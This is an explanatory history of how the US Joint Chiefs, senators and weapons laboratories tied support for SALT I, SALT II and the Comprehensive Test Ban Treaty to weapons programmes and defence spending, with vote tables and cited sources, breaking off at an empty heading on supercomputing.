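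On 2 June the Joint Chiefs set out their terms in a memorandum to Melvin Laird, the defence secretary. They asked for three assurances, in the form of a national programme that the government would review every year:

1. A broad range of intelligence work to verify Soviet compliance.
2. "Aggressive" improvement and modernisation of American forces.
3. "Vigorous" research and development.

The language resembled that of the 1963 safeguards, but this time the Joint Chiefs named the weapons. They wanted full support for the B-1 and Trident, and faster early work on a submarine-launched cruise missile. They asked for prototypes of a short-range system to protect missile silos, known as hard-site defence, and for immediate steps towards a missile-defence site around Washington. They also wanted enough nuclear material for new warheads.

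Poole records two main reasons for the Joint Chiefs' requests. The Soviet Union had larger missiles, so it could overturn the American lead in warheads if it developed MIRVs. The United States also had to be able to expand its forces quickly in case the agreements collapsed and the Soviet Union rapidly resumed the forbidden activity, known as breakout. One of the Chiefs' terms for accepting the agreements involved no spending. They argued "strongly" against any further restrictions, such as a comprehensive test ban.

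Several days later Laird asked Congress for $168 million to pay for the assurances. A White House aide estimated that cutting back missile defence under the agreements would save about $700 million in fiscal 1973, the year to June 1973, or around $540 million after the new work was paid for. Hunt adds that Laird took his revisions to congressional committees without asking the president or submitting them to the budget office.

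### Laird's threat and Nixon's answer

Laird made the condition public on 6 June, when he told reporters that he could not support the agreements if Congress rejected money for the new submarine and other offensive weapons. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, Secretary of State Rogers, and the President's Assistant*, the transcript of a White House tape from later that month, describes the remark in an editor's note. Secretary of State William Rogers was about to testify and expected senators to ask whether the agreements depended on the weapons.

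Nixon thought that Laird had been "too belligerent, too threatening", though he understood that Laird was talking to his own constituency. He feared that tying the weapons to ratification would start a fight with Fulbright, still chairman of the Foreign Relations Committee, and like-minded senators. Rogers worried that Henry Jackson, who had pressed for firm commitments in 1963, might hold up the agreements until he had seen the defence budget. Kissinger suggested saying that the administration strongly supported both the agreements and the weapons, and that each was justified in its own right. Nixon agreed, saying he was for the submarine, the bomber and the rest, "but I wouldn't link it".

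An explicit link would have given senators who disliked Trident a reason to turn against SALT I, and senators who wanted Trident a reason to delay it. Under Nixon's approach, he could still win votes from both groups, and he did not have to silence the people who were making the link. Moorer repeated the Joint Chiefs' terms to the Foreign Relations Committee. According to Arms Control Wonk (2012), a specialist website, Laird told the Senate Armed Services Committee that "peace cannot be bought cheaply". The site describes his and Moorer's support as "predicated upon" funding for Trident, a new bomber and cruise missiles.

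Some critics of SALT I thought the link between ratification and military spending should have been tighter. William Van Cleave, a former adviser to the American delegation, opposed the agreements but could not imagine the Senate rejecting them. In his testimony of 25 July (Van Cleave, 1972, *Military Implications of the Treaty on the Limitations of Antiballistic Missile Systems*), he advised senators to vote "Yes, but…" and to put the "but" into defence appropriations. He argued that people who complained that new weapons were inconsistent with arms control should blame the agreements, which had left the country's strategic problems unsolved.

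The Senate approved the ABM Treaty on 3 August by 88 votes to 2. Congress approved the Interim Agreement by joint resolution, 329 to 7 in the House and 88 to 2 in the Senate. Before its final vote on the agreement, the Senate adopted an amendment by Jackson, 56 to 35, calling for equal numbers of weapons in any future treaty. The Joint Chiefs had failed to get equal totals in Moscow, but the amendment wrote the principle into the law approving the agreement. It required no spending, and it restricted what later presidents could offer the Soviet Union more directly than any of the weapons did.

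### How much of it was already planned

Kissinger maintained that the programmes were things the administration was "determined to do anyway". The dates largely support him on Trident. David Packard, Laird's deputy, authorised a faster schedule in December 1971, aiming to deploy the first submarine in 1978. Nixon's budget of 24 January 1972 funded this schedule, more than three months before Moorer made the submarine a condition. The State Department's *Conversation Among President Nixon, the President's Assistant for National Security Affairs (Kissinger)* contains a second tape, from before the summit, in which Nixon said that he did not want to "give away that submarine thing" and Kissinger said that any agreement had to preserve it. Development of the B-1 had begun in 1969.

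The SALT talks helped speed up Trident. Earlier in the same round of planning, Packard had meant to delay the first submarine until fiscal 1984. In October 1971 Laird urged Kissinger to fund early deployment of new missile submarines, because he thought the Soviet negotiators were avoiding any real limit on offensive weapons. Hunt notes that the Pentagon also preferred Trident to an improved version of its existing submarines because it would increase pressure for a quick freeze on submarine missiles. Some senators therefore suspected that Trident was a bargaining ploy, which Laird denied. Trident had been useful as pressure on Moscow, but nobody offered to give it up, and by May the Joint Chiefs had made it a condition of their support for SALT I.

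The Joint Chiefs had also disagreed about both weapons months earlier. In December 1971 General William Westmoreland, the Army chief of staff, wanted to keep Trident in development, and General John Ryan of the Air Force wanted to defer a decision on it. Zumwalt wanted to confine the B-1 to research and development. Each man was objecting to another service's weapon. By 17 May 1972 their joint force plan included eight Tridents and 135 B-1s by mid-1981, and on 2 June they demanded full support for both. The agreements gave the services a common occasion to press for this compromise but did not create it, since the plan came before the signing. No service had to give up its own programme to support the treaty.

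The specific additions after the signing were modest. Laird's $168 million was about 0.2 per cent of the nearly $82 billion in new spending authority Nixon had requested for the Pentagon in January. In August and September the Pentagon approved plans to start twelve Tridents between fiscal 1974 and 1978, spread bombers over more bases more quickly, and begin early work on an improved Minuteman III missile. After a protest from the Joint Chiefs, it also kept the option of building more Minuteman IIIs. The Navy was to start developing a cruise missile. Of the named weapons, the cruise missile probably gained the most from the bargain, because it was at the earliest stage and the Joint Chiefs had asked specifically for faster work on it.

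Nixon gave conflicting accounts of what the country would have spent without SALT I. Van Cleave noted that he had spoken of an extra $15 billion a year if there were no agreements, a figure that a defender of SALT I could cite. But in private Nixon told Rogers and Kissinger that there wasn't "a prayer" of getting a crash programme of offensive weapons through Congress, and that by refusing the money Congress would have limited everything that the agreements limited. If his private view was right, SALT I did not prevent a large American build-up, and the compensation deal did not fund one.

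### Trident's narrow votes in Congress

The Joint Chiefs' condition could still have protected programmes that the administration already wanted, and Trident needed protection. *Funding the Schlesinger Doctrine*, from the Office of the Secretary of Defense Historical Office, describes a series of close votes on the submarine, beginning in 1972, when the Senate Armed Services Committee came within one vote of cutting its funds. The table adds two floor votes from that summer, taken from Voteview's database of congressional roll calls (*92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 718* and *92nd Congress > Senate > Vote 722*).

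| Date | Question | For | Against |
|---|---|---|---|
| 27 July 1972 | Remove about $500 million for speeding up Trident | 39 | 47 |
| 1 August 1972 | Cap new defence funds at $77.63 billion | 33 | 59 |
| 3 August 1972 | Approve the ABM Treaty | 88 | 2 |
| 1 August 1973 | Cut Trident by $885 million (committee) | 8 | 7 |
| 3 August 1973 | The same cut, on a second vote (committee) | 7 | 8 |
| 27 September 1973 | The same cut, on the Senate floor | 47 | 49 |

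Removing the Trident money would have required five senators to change sides in July 1972, a week before the treaty vote, but only two in September 1973, after the treaty had been ratified. The narrower margin is consistent with the link having helped Trident while the agreements were pending, but any of several other differences might explain it. The cut proposed in 1973 was much larger, American troops had left Vietnam, and Thomas McIntyre, the New Hampshire Democrat who proposed the cut, could point to rampant inflation.

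By 1973, Trident's supporters had other arguments too. Zumwalt said that new submarines would put pressure on the Soviet Union in the next round of talks. Jackson, who led the floor debate for Trident, warned that the country would suffer in the 1980s for neglecting its deterrent in the 1970s. James Schlesinger, who became defence secretary that year, had initially doubted whether the submarine was worth its cost, but he concluded that Soviet expansion made it necessary. He also thought it was "too late" to turn against a weapon that had become a symbol of American strength.

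Luck also played a part. Zumwalt was suspicious of the proxy vote a colleague had cast on Barry Goldwater's behalf in the committee's first vote, so he telephoned Goldwater, who was fishing off California. Goldwater said his colleague must have misunderstood his instructions and asked for a second vote, which reversed the first. Congress eventually gave the Navy $1.26 billion of the $1.7 billion it had requested for fiscal 1974, which was enough to start the first submarine but slowed the later ones.

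Senators could also cite arms control as a reason to refuse the spending that the Joint Chiefs had demanded in return for supporting SALT I. In *The Detente Dilemma*, an excerpt from his memoirs published in Time, Kissinger recalled that the administration managed to raise the defence budget by about 5 per cent after the Vietnam ceasefire and SALT I, but that every new weapon met objections, including that it would endanger the SALT talks.

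### What became of Trident, the B-1 and the Washington site

The Joint Chiefs had asked for Trident to be built quickly, but the first submarine entered service in 1981, three years later than Packard had planned and four years after the Interim Agreement's five-year term had ended. In February 1974 Schlesinger had tried to calm the programme's critics by cutting the planned rate of construction from three submarines a year to two. By 1997 the Navy had 18 Trident submarines, each able to carry 24 missiles, although it had originally planned only ten.

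The B-1 fared worse because its price kept rising. The estimated cost per aircraft rose from just over $40 million in 1973 to $94 million in late 1976. Congress complained but kept funding the bomber. In June 1975 the Senate voted 57 to 32 against George McGovern's amendment to remove its funds, according to Voteview's *94th Congress > Senate > Vote 206*. In 1976 Congress left the decision on production to the winner of the presidential election and provided $87 million a month to keep the programme going until February 1977. Jimmy Carter cancelled the B-1 in June 1977.

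Carter preferred to upgrade the B-52s and arm them with long-range cruise missiles. Zumwalt had similarly argued in December 1971 that B-52s could still reach their targets if they carried short-range missiles and cruising decoys. Ronald Reagan later revived the B-1 in a modified form, the B-1B, which became operational in 1986. The Air Force got its bomber 14 years after SALT I, but probably more because of Reagan's own policies than because of anything the Joint Chiefs had secured from Nixon.

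The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think-tank, published *SALT I Revisited* in 1979, while the Senate was preparing to consider SALT II. *SALT I Revisited* pointed out that Laird had named Trident, the B-1 and site defence as necessary to maintain a deterrent under SALT I, and that by 1977 only Trident was still viable. It argued that a president can promise compensating weapons, but Congress may refuse the money and the next president may cancel them. The Heritage Foundation was making a case against SALT II, but the history of these three programmes supports it on this point.

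The White House itself had little faith in the missile-defence site promised for Washington. In January 1972 Laird wrote to Nixon that he was convinced a defence of the capital was politically feasible as part of an arms-control agreement. The Joint Chiefs wanted it too, although they would have preferred three sites for each side. But *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written by Kissinger's staff around the time of the Moscow summit, listed a "useless Washington defense that no one wants" among the likely criticisms of the treaty.

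In the June conversation with Nixon and Rogers, Kissinger called the Washington site the "one major mistake" of the negotiation. He thought the United States could have kept its second missile-field site, at Malmstrom in Montana, if it had held firm, but that Nixon had been in no position to overrule Laird, the Joint Chiefs and his other advisers. Nixon recalled asking at an earlier meeting "who in the hell wants to build" the Washington site, but he still told Rogers to say in public that the country needed it. The three men could think of some uses for it, such as preserving the technology and protecting the cities around Washington from a small attack.

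General Royal Allison, who represented the Joint Chiefs at the talks, had warned in March that Congress might never fund the Washington site. He feared that the United States would end up defending only Grand Forks, North Dakota, while the Soviet Union defended both Moscow and a missile field. Congress paid to finish Grand Forks, which was 90 per cent complete in mid-1972 and shut down in 1975, but it never funded Washington. The demand for a Washington site therefore cost taxpayers very little, but it used one of the two sites the treaty allowed the United States for a system that was never built.

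### The cruise missile

The submarine-launched cruise missile attracted less attention than Trident or the B-1 in 1972, but it caused more trouble for later negotiators. In June it was still a concept. By September the Pentagon had decided that the Navy should begin developing it. The program eventually produced the Tomahawk, a subsonic missile that flies low for hundreds of miles and fits in an ordinary torpedo tube.

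SALT I depended on counting large objects. Each government used its own satellites and other instruments to find the other's silos and missile submarines, and each promised not to interfere with the other's monitoring. This method does not work well for cruise missiles. A navy can store them out of sight, many kinds of warship and submarine can carry them, and a nuclear version looks much like a conventional one. To check a limit on nuclear cruise missiles at sea, inspectors would probably have to board warships, which the US Navy strongly resisted.

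Cruise missiles also changed the argument over bombers. A Pentagon study in 1974 concluded that long-range missiles launched from aircraft could not match the versatility of a bomber able to penetrate Soviet defences. Donald Rumsfeld, the defence secretary in 1976, called comparing the two "mixing apples and oranges", though he conceded that for the missile "the price is right". Carter gave the price more weight. SALT I had limited neither the air-launched missile nor the Navy's separate submarine-launched one. The Joint Chiefs had demanded the submarine-launched missile and the bomber in the same memorandum, but the success of the air-launched missile weakened the case for the bomber.

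In November 1974 Brezhnev and President Gerald Ford agreed in outline on equal ceilings for missiles and bombers, as the Jackson amendment required. The two governments spent much of the next four and a half years arguing about which cruise missiles to count or forbid. SALT II would have only temporarily banned the deployment of long-range cruise missiles on ships and submarines, and the treaty never came into force. The Navy began deploying the Tomahawk in the early 1980s. The United States deployed a land-based version in Western Europe in 1983, but later had to destroy it under the ban on intermediate-range missiles that the Senate approved in 1988.

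The 1972 memorandum was only one cause of this. The Soviet navy had carried cruise missiles since around 1960, and improvements in small engines and guidance would have made longer-range weapons attractive to the Pentagon even without SALT I. But the Joint Chiefs had asked for faster work on a weapon that would be very hard to cover in the next set of limits, and Laird had presented money for such programmes as a condition of supporting SALT I. When the United States and the Soviet Union signed the START treaty in 1991, they still had no agreed way to verify cruise missiles at sea. The treaty's limits left these missiles out, and each government made a separate political promise to deploy no more than 880 long-range nuclear ones.

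## SALT II and the defence budget increase that outlived the treaty

Jimmy Carter and Leonid Brezhnev signed SALT II in Vienna on 18 June 1979. The treaty set the equal totals that Congress had called for in 1972. The limit for each country was 2,400 missile launchers and heavy bombers combined, falling to 2,250 by the end of 1981, with lower limits on missiles with MIRVs and bombers with cruise missiles. Each country could also deploy one new type of ICBM carrying up to ten warheads. According to the Federation of American Scientists, the agreement also included a short protocol, which put off the hardest questions about mobile ICBMs and cruise missiles, and a statement of principles for the next round of talks.

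Six months later Carter gave up on a Senate vote. By then he had approved the MX missile and promised faster growth in defence spending, partly to win the Senate's consent. Neither commitment depended on the treaty coming into force.

### Why Carter faced a higher price than Nixon

In his inaugural address, Carter called the elimination of all nuclear weapons his ultimate goal. Just before taking office, he had told the Joint Chiefs that he was thinking of cutting each side to as few as 200 ICBM launchers. The United States then had 1,054. In March 1977 his secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, took a proposal for deep cuts to Moscow, and Brezhnev rejected it within days.

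Carter cancelled the B-1 bomber that June. Kreps and colleagues note that Vance called the decision "politically costly" because critics took it as evidence that the president was soft on defence. It also left the United States with no new bomber to trade for limits on the Backfire, a Soviet aircraft that the Joint Chiefs thought could reach American targets. *The Joint Chiefs of Staff and National Policy 1977-1980*, an official history (Rearden and Foulks 2015), describes the cancellation as a major blow to the Chiefs' hopes of modernising the nuclear forces.

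Nixon had promised the services weapons he already wanted. Carter had come to office believing that military spending was much too high, so most of what he could offer meant giving up a position of his own. He also had less credibility as a judge of the treaty's safety, because senators knew he wanted fewer nuclear weapons anyway.

Carter's party controlled the Senate, but several Democrats were as hawkish as the Republicans. Two days after the elections of November 1978, Madeleine Albright, who handled relations with Congress for the National Security Council, wrote in a memorandum that the administration had to keep every vote it had and win over 20 of the 24 undecided senators.

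The White House therefore looked for a senator whom undecided colleagues would follow. It first hoped to win over Henry Jackson, and to please him it had let his protégé, General Edward Rowny, represent the Joint Chiefs at the talks. But Rowny resigned on the eve of the signing and campaigned against the treaty, which Jackson compared to the appeasement of Hitler at Munich. Howard Baker, the Republican leader, had helped Carter ratify the Panama Canal treaties, but he had presidential ambitions. In May 1979 two White House aides predicted he would make the administration "pay a huge and well-publicized price for his support". Baker announced his opposition to the treaty on 27 June.

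That left Sam Nunn, a conservative Georgia Democrat with a reputation for defence expertise. SALT was hard to follow. Lawton Chiles of Florida told a reporter that it "hurts your head", and most senators looked for a colleague they could trust.

### What the Joint Chiefs gained

The Joint Chiefs had listed their terms in a single memorandum in 1972. With Carter, they pressed the same point in meetings and papers over more than two years. In October 1977 they told him that they wanted modernisation to proceed without interruption, and before the Vienna summit they warned that without modernisation the treaty would "simply codify the existing unsatisfactory situation". An anonymous Pentagon official wrote in 1979 that the administration had obtained their support through "a silent bargaining process".

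Their main gain was the MX missile. Soviet missiles were becoming accurate enough to threaten existing Minuteman silos, and the Joint Chiefs wanted a larger, more accurate missile that could survive an attack by moving around. Carter agreed to full-scale development at a National Security Council meeting on 4 June 1979, though he wrote in his diary of a "nauseating" feeling and a "gross waste of money".

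The White House announced the decision on the MX missile on 8 June, ten days before the signing. In *Remarks by the Deputy Press Secretary on the President's Decision*, Granum (1979) told reporters that the missile would be mobile and that SALT II permitted this. The treaty's protocol forbade mobile ICBMs until the end of 1981, but the MX would not be ready before the middle of the decade.

People disagreed even at the time about whether Carter approved the MX missile to help get SALT II ratified. The White House vigorously denied it, while The New York Review of Books said there was "no doubt" that he was trying to reduce opposition in the Senate. The official history largely supports the magazine's view. Many senators had said they needed a decision on the MX before they could make up their minds about the treaty, and one Senate aide recalled that the two became "as intertwined as the fibers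 of a rope". The White House also insisted on coordinating all speeches and testimony about the missile.

The order of Carter's decisions is further evidence that SALT II influenced his approval of the MX. The case for the missile rested on its ability to survive a Soviet attack, which depended on where the United States put it. Carter approved the missile in June but did not choose a basing system until September. He could have settled both questions together if his only concern had been protecting the force, but a summit two weeks away gave him a reason to announce the missile first.

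According to the State Department, the plan Carter announced on 7 September called for 200 missiles in the western states at a projected cost of $33 billion. Each missile would move among 23 shelters, so the Soviet Union would have to attack all 4,600 shelters to be sure of destroying all the missiles. Time explained that one warhead could not destroy two shelters spaced about 6,000 feet apart.

Hiding the MX missiles from Soviet targeters made it harder to prove to Soviet inspectors that there were only 200. Carter had therefore chosen horizontal shelters with roofs that could open several times a year, so that satellites could count the missiles inside. Granum had also suggested that the size of the deployment could depend on progress in SALT III, which made the MX a possible bargaining chip in the next negotiation as well as compensation in the SALT II debate.

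On 11 July the Joint Chiefs endorsed the treaty as "a modest but useful contribution to our national interests", though they had not got everything they wanted. The treaty did not limit the Soviet Backfire bomber, and the Soviet side gave only a separate written assurance that it would build no more than 30 a year. Carter also did not revive the B-1 bomber, though the Chiefs had asked him to.

Some of the Joint Chiefs also had reasons to support SALT II that were unrelated to the MX. Admiral Thomas Hayward, the head of the Navy, expected that without a treaty the government would spend more on nuclear forces and take the money from his shipbuilding programme. The chairman, General David Jones, feared that Congress would fund no new weapons if the treaty failed. Their endorsement probably depended partly on the missile and partly on what they expected to happen to their budgets without SALT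 II.

### Nunn's letter and Carter's answer

Carter had promised the NATO allies in 1977 that he would increase American defence spending by about 3 per cent a year after inflation. When the Senate hearings began in July 1979, Nunn complained that the administration was backing away even from that promise and had few plans to build the weapons the treaty allowed. He said he would support SALT II only in return for a substantially larger defence budget. Carter publicly resisted on 27 July. On 2 August Nunn and two colleagues wrote to him asking for "real increases of at least 4 to 5 percent".

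| Date | Proposal | Annual growth after inflation |
|---|---|---|
| January 1979 | Carter's budget for fiscal 1980 | 3.1% in spending |
| Mid-1979 | Joint Chiefs' recommendation | 5% |
| 2 August 1979 | Nunn and two colleagues | At least 4–5% |
| 12 December 1979 | Carter's five-year plan | Over 4.5% on average in funding |
| January 1980 | Carter's budget for fiscal 1981 | 3.3% in spending |

Kreps and colleagues write that Nunn demanded more than the Joint Chiefs wanted, and treat the difference as Carter's ratification premium. Rearden and Foulks, however, show that the Joint Chiefs had been asking for 5 per cent themselves, and that they told the Senate the treaty needed a national commitment to higher spending. Harold Brown, the defence secretary, had held the Pentagon's official request to 3 per cent. Nunn therefore made his vote conditional on about the same increase that the Joint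 Chiefs had failed to win in the budget process.

Carter was reluctant partly for political reasons. His advisers worried about appearing to buy ratification when inflation was high, and a large increase could cost him votes on the left. On 2 March, five months before Nunn's letter, George McGovern, Mark Hatfield and William Proxmire had urged him not to violate the spirit of SALT by increasing weapons that the treaty did not cover. Their objection would apply to any compensation deal. The Soviet Union does not seem to have objected to the extra spending.

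Carter gave way slowly. In September he asked Congress for another $2.7 billion, but only to cover fuel and other costs that had risen with inflation. In early October he agreed to part of the increase.

Carter made the main promise in a White House speech on 12 December, published as *United States Defense Policy Remarks to Members of the Business Council* (1979). Funding authority, the money the Pentagon may commit to contracts, would exceed $157 billion in fiscal 1981, more than 5 per cent above his previous request after inflation. It would grow by an average of more than 4.5 per cent a year over five years. Actual spending would rise by just over 3 per cent in the first year, because the Pentagon pays for ships and aircraft over several years. Nunn could therefore claim that he had got his figure, while Carter could say that the next year's spending would grow about as fast as before.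 Kreps and colleagues describe the promise as around 4 per cent.

Carter also argued in the speech that without SALT II, nuclear weapons would take more of the defence budget, whatever its size, and leave less for conventional forces. He later said that Nunn had used the treaty "in a legitimate fashion" to extract promises of higher spending.

Even after this promise, Nunn and 18 other senators wrote to Carter about the declining American military position and the treaty's terms. Carter replied on 17 December in his *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty Letter to 19 Members of the Senate* (1979). He welcomed their praise for the five-year defence plan, proposed early meetings and said he still expected "prompt ratification". But the 19 senators could supply more than half of the 34 votes needed to defeat the treaty.

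### Why the Senate never voted

The first serious setback came in late August, when officials' private argument about a Soviet brigade in Cuba became public. The brigade had probably been there since the missile crisis of 1962, and reports of Soviet military activity on the island were common. But the news seemed to show that American intelligence had missed several thousand troops 90 miles from Florida, which was awkward for an administration claiming it could detect violations of SALT II. The dispute delayed the Senate's hearings and damaged confidence in Carter.

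Iranian militants seized the American embassy in Tehran on 4 November, but the Foreign Relations Committee still approved SALT II that month by 9 votes to 6. In December the Armed Services Committee adopted a report, which Jackson had drafted, calling the treaty "not in the national security interests of the United States". Nunn voted against releasing the report and was reportedly leaning towards ratification.

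Soviet troops invaded Afghanistan in the last week of December. Carter concluded that he could no longer get two-thirds of the Senate and withdrew the treaty from consideration at the beginning of 1980. Nunn had asked for more defence spending in return for his support on the assumption that the Soviet Union would keep its side of the agreement. After the invasion, far fewer senators were willing to assume that, and more defence spending could not answer their objection.

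Dan Caldwell, who wrote a 1991 book on the ratification debate, thinks the treaty would have passed if the Senate had voted in "middle to late August". Some evidence supports this. One conservative opponent told the Washington Post, "I smell ratification." The Joint Chiefs had endorsed SALT II, Nunn had said what he wanted, and the news about Cuba had not yet broken.

But no vote was imminent in August. Carter had rejected Nunn's figure and had not yet offered another, and the Foreign Relations Committee did not finish until November. Nunn said he could not in "good conscience" vote for the treaty without a firm commitment on spending. Nearly a third of senators had been undecided at the signing. Rearden and Foulks suspect that the withdrawal spared Carter either a defeat or amendments that would have reopened the negotiations.

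Caldwell's August majority therefore depends on Carter having agreed to the defence budget increase about four months earlier than he did. If he had, the treaty might well have passed. His delay kept the spending commitment down for a few months but left SALT II exposed to events in Cuba, Iran and Afghanistan.

### What remained without ratification

The Senate never voted on SALT II, but in May 1980 Carter said that the United States would observe its limits as long as the Soviet Union did. Ronald Reagan later took the same position, and Brezhnev made a similar statement, according to *Strategic Arms Limitation Treaty II Treaty (1979)*, a summary on the Atomic Archive website. Both countries largely kept to the main ceilings until late 1986, when the United States deliberately exceeded one. Carter thus obtained much of the restraint he wanted without Senate approval, but it lasted only as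 long as both countries' leaders chose to continue it.

The MX also survived, giving the United States a more powerful missile but not the protection that had justified it. Reagan kept the missile but cancelled the 4,600 shelters, saying that they would be as vulnerable as the existing silos (Reagan Library, 1981). Disputes between the services, competition for money and opposition in Congress then reduced the planned force from 200 missiles to 50, all in existing silos (Zwart, 2012).

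Carter sent Congress the larger defence budget in January 1980, after he had given up on a vote on the treaty. He requested $158.7 billion in funding authority, close to the figure in his December speech. Brown told Congress that there had not been time to include the full effect of events in Afghanistan, so this budget is the best guide to what Carter had promised before the invasion.

Raising annual growth in the defence budget from 3 to 4.5 per cent, as promised, would have added about $34 billion over five years at 1980 prices, starting from the $135.5 billion that Carter had requested for fiscal 1980. Much of the MX missile's $33 billion cost would have come out of the same budget, so the two figures should not be added together.

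Nunn's demand does not explain all of the $34 billion. As early as March 1978, before there was a treaty to vote on, Brown reported that the Joint Chiefs, Congress and his own staff were pressing for growth of up to 5 per cent. Time's *Getting Tougher*, published after the December speech, gave the Soviet build-up as Carter's main motive and the hostage crisis as another, though it added that the increase improved the treaty's chances. Several of the new programmes, including ships to store Marine equipment near distant trouble spots, had more to do with the Persian Gulf than with SALT.

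But the treaty gave supporters of higher spending a public forum and a ratification vote they could withhold. The Heritage Foundation's *Assessing Defense Spending* (1979) observed that the SALT II hearings had revived the debate over the defence budget. Carter had resisted a 5 per cent increase when only the Joint Chiefs were asking for it, and began to move towards it after Nunn tied it to ratification. The bargain probably explains some of the increase and much of its timing. The link to the treaty is closer for the MX missile, because Carter personally opposed it but approved it just before the summit. Reagan's decision to keep the missile suggests that a later president might have built it even without the treaty.

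The Soviet invasion of Afghanistan and the 1980 election explain most of the budget increases that followed. In January 1981, shortly before leaving office, Carter asked for another $6.3 billion for the current fiscal year. Of this, $1.4 billion was for the new rapid deployment force and related work, and the rest covered inflation, including a $3 billion military pay rise that Congress had ordered. He also requested $196.4 billion in funding authority for fiscal 1982.

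The Joint Chiefs still considered this inadequate. They had told a House subcommittee in May 1980 that defence should take 6 to 7 per cent of national output instead of the planned 5. Reagan had campaigned on a much larger build-up, and his administration soon replaced Carter's budget with a bigger one. By then Reagan wanted to spend more than Nunn's 4 to 5 per cent.

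## Stockpile stewardship and the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty

The first of the 1963 safeguards was a promise of vigorous underground testing, which the Limited Test Ban Treaty allowed. The Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty (CTBT) of 1996 would ban nuclear explosions everywhere, so the Clinton administration instead offered the Joint Chiefs and the weapons laboratories a large research programme for maintaining nuclear weapons without tests. Congress funded the programme and the Joint Chiefs supported the treaty, but the Senate rejected it in October 1999.

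### From five safeguards to six

In 1974 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit underground weapons tests to 150 kilotons, and in 1976 they extended the limit to peaceful explosions. The United States later insisted on stronger verification, and the Senate did not approve the two treaties until September 1990, when it voted 98 to 0. The accompanying declaration called for "effective and continuing" underground tests, whereas the Joint Chiefs had once wanted "aggressive" ones. It also divided the earlier promise on detection into two safeguards, one for monitoring treaties and another for intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes.

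In 1992, with the Cold War over, Congress passed a nine-month moratorium on nuclear testing, which George H. W. Bush signed into law that October. Clinton extended the moratorium, and on 11 August 1995 he announced that he would seek a ban on nuclear explosions of any size, subject to six safeguards. The Arms Control Association's *1999 CTBT Safeguards* reproduces the version of the safeguards he sent to the Senate in 1997, which the Congressional Research Service calls virtually identical to the 1995 version.

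| Safeguard | Senate declaration, 1990 | Clinton, 1995 |
|---|---|---|
| A | Underground tests to gain knowledge and improve weapons | Stockpile stewardship, to maintain confidence that existing weapons are safe and reliable |
| B | Modern laboratories that attract and keep scientists | The same |
| C | A basic capability to resume tests that treaties prohibit | The same, now including all underground tests |
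| D | Research on monitoring treaties | The same |
| E | Intelligence on foreign nuclear programmes | The same |
| F | None | Readiness to leave the treaty if officials could no longer certify a critical weapon |

Safeguard A no longer mentioned improving weapons, only keeping them reliable. Under Safeguard F, if the secretaries of defence and energy could no longer certify a type of weapon that they considered critical to deterrence, the president, in consultation with Congress, would "be prepared to withdraw" from the treaty and test. The laboratory directors and the commander of the nuclear forces would advise the two secretaries. The stricter version that senators debated in 1999 required the president to withdraw if he decided that testing was necessary.

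Safeguard F gave the laboratory directors unusual influence. Each year they would help judge whether the country could do without nuclear tests, while running the programme meant to make that possible. Congress would also have had a reason to keep funding the programme, because neglecting it could lead to a failed certification and withdrawal from the treaty.

### What the laboratories do instead of testing

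In a typical American weapon, conventional explosives crush a plutonium core, called a pit, until it starts a chain reaction. The energy from this first stage sets off a larger second one. An underground test showed whether the whole sequence worked. Stewardship examines parts of the sequence separately and relies on computers to combine the results:

- Surveillance teams monitor weapons in the stockpile for signs of ageing.
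- An X-ray machine, the Dual-Axis Radiographic Hydrotest Facility, takes detailed pictures of mock pits as explosives crush them. The mock pits contain no plutonium, so they cannot produce a nuclear explosion.
- The National Ignition Facility, the world's largest laser, heats and compresses tiny targets until they reach conditions like those inside an exploding weapon, including fusion.
- Subcritical experiments in Nevada subject nuclear material to explosive shocks without starting a self-sustaining chain reaction.
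- Computer simulations calculate how a complete weapon would behave.

The simulations depend on data from past nuclear tests. Scientists simulate a weapon design that the United States once tested and compare the results with measurements from that test. If the results match closely enough, the scientists change a detail, such as the condition of an ageing part, and run the simulation again. They repeat this many times to estimate the weapon's margin, meaning how far conditions could worsen before it failed. Larzelere (2009), in *Delivering Insight*, a history of the computing programme, explains that the laboratories then check whether the weapon stays within acceptable margins despite the remaining uncertainties.

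This method is most reliable for weapons that closely resemble ones the laboratories have tested. When engineers renovated the W76, the most numerous American warhead, they kept its nuclear parts as close to the original as possible, because small differences can greatly affect performance. They even worked hard to re-create the process for making Fogbank, an obscure material.

By 2009 the secretaries of energy and defence had told the president in 13 annual assessments that the weapons were safe and reliable without testing. The laboratories whose work supported these assessments also received much of the programme's money, so they had an interest in its success. But their directors also complained in public. Michael Anastasio, the director of Los Alamos, warned that tight budgets and rising costs were putting "the fundamental premise of Stockpile Stewardship" at risk.

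Congress appropriated $68.9 billion for stewardship from fiscal 1996 to 2008, an average of $5.3 billion a year. It usually gave slightly more than the president requested, and from fiscal 1997 the annual amount grew by an average of 5.2 per cent before inflation. The weapons laboratories received $3.3 billion of this money in fiscal 2008. The $68.9 billion covers the Energy Department's whole budget for "Weapons Activities", so it can't all be attributed to the treaty. The government would have paid for factories, laboratories and warhead maintenance even if testing had continued.

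### How the laboratories came to support a ban

The laboratories badly needed a new purpose in the early 1990s. Their budgets had grown during Reagan's missile-defence programme, but the Cold War had ended and Congress was trying to reduce the deficit. Victor Reis took charge of the Energy Department's weapons complex in August 1993 with instructions to shrink it in an orderly way. He knew Clinton wanted a test ban. In a 2005 interview with Larzelere, Reis recalled that his first task was to "save the Laboratories, and the CTBT provided the reason for doing that". He thought the laboratories were best at big experiments, and that powerful computers could give them "virtual testing".

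Clinton needed the laboratory directors' support, because few senators would take a politician's word that weapons would work without testing. When he endorsed the total ban in August 1995, he said that the directors and the energy secretary had assured him that stewardship could maintain the deterrent. It is less clear how his administration obtained this assurance than how the Joint Chiefs stated their terms in 1963 and 1972. Reis's account suggests that the treaty and the laboratories' budgets supported each other from the start, but it does not show that any director demanded a particular sum.

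The laboratory directors were vouching for a capability that did not yet exist. Siegfried Hecker of Los Alamos told Congress in March 1996 that the three-dimensional calculations needed for future assessments would take 100 years on existing machines. Paul Robinson of Sandia testified that spring that scientists still did not understand some aspects of nuclear explosive design "at the level of physical principles". Bruce Tarter, then director of Livermore, later recalled being "very skeptical" of the computing plan, though he came to think it had been great for the laboratory.

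Hecker's and Robinson's testimony was a good argument for buying larger computers, but it was also useful to opponents of a test ban. Floyd Spence, the Republican chairman of the House National Security Committee, quoted both men in an October 1996 report subtitled *Erosion by Design*. But JASON, a group of independent scientists that advises the government, reviewed the computing programme that summer and concluded that the laboratories were on a good path.

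### The supercomputing programme

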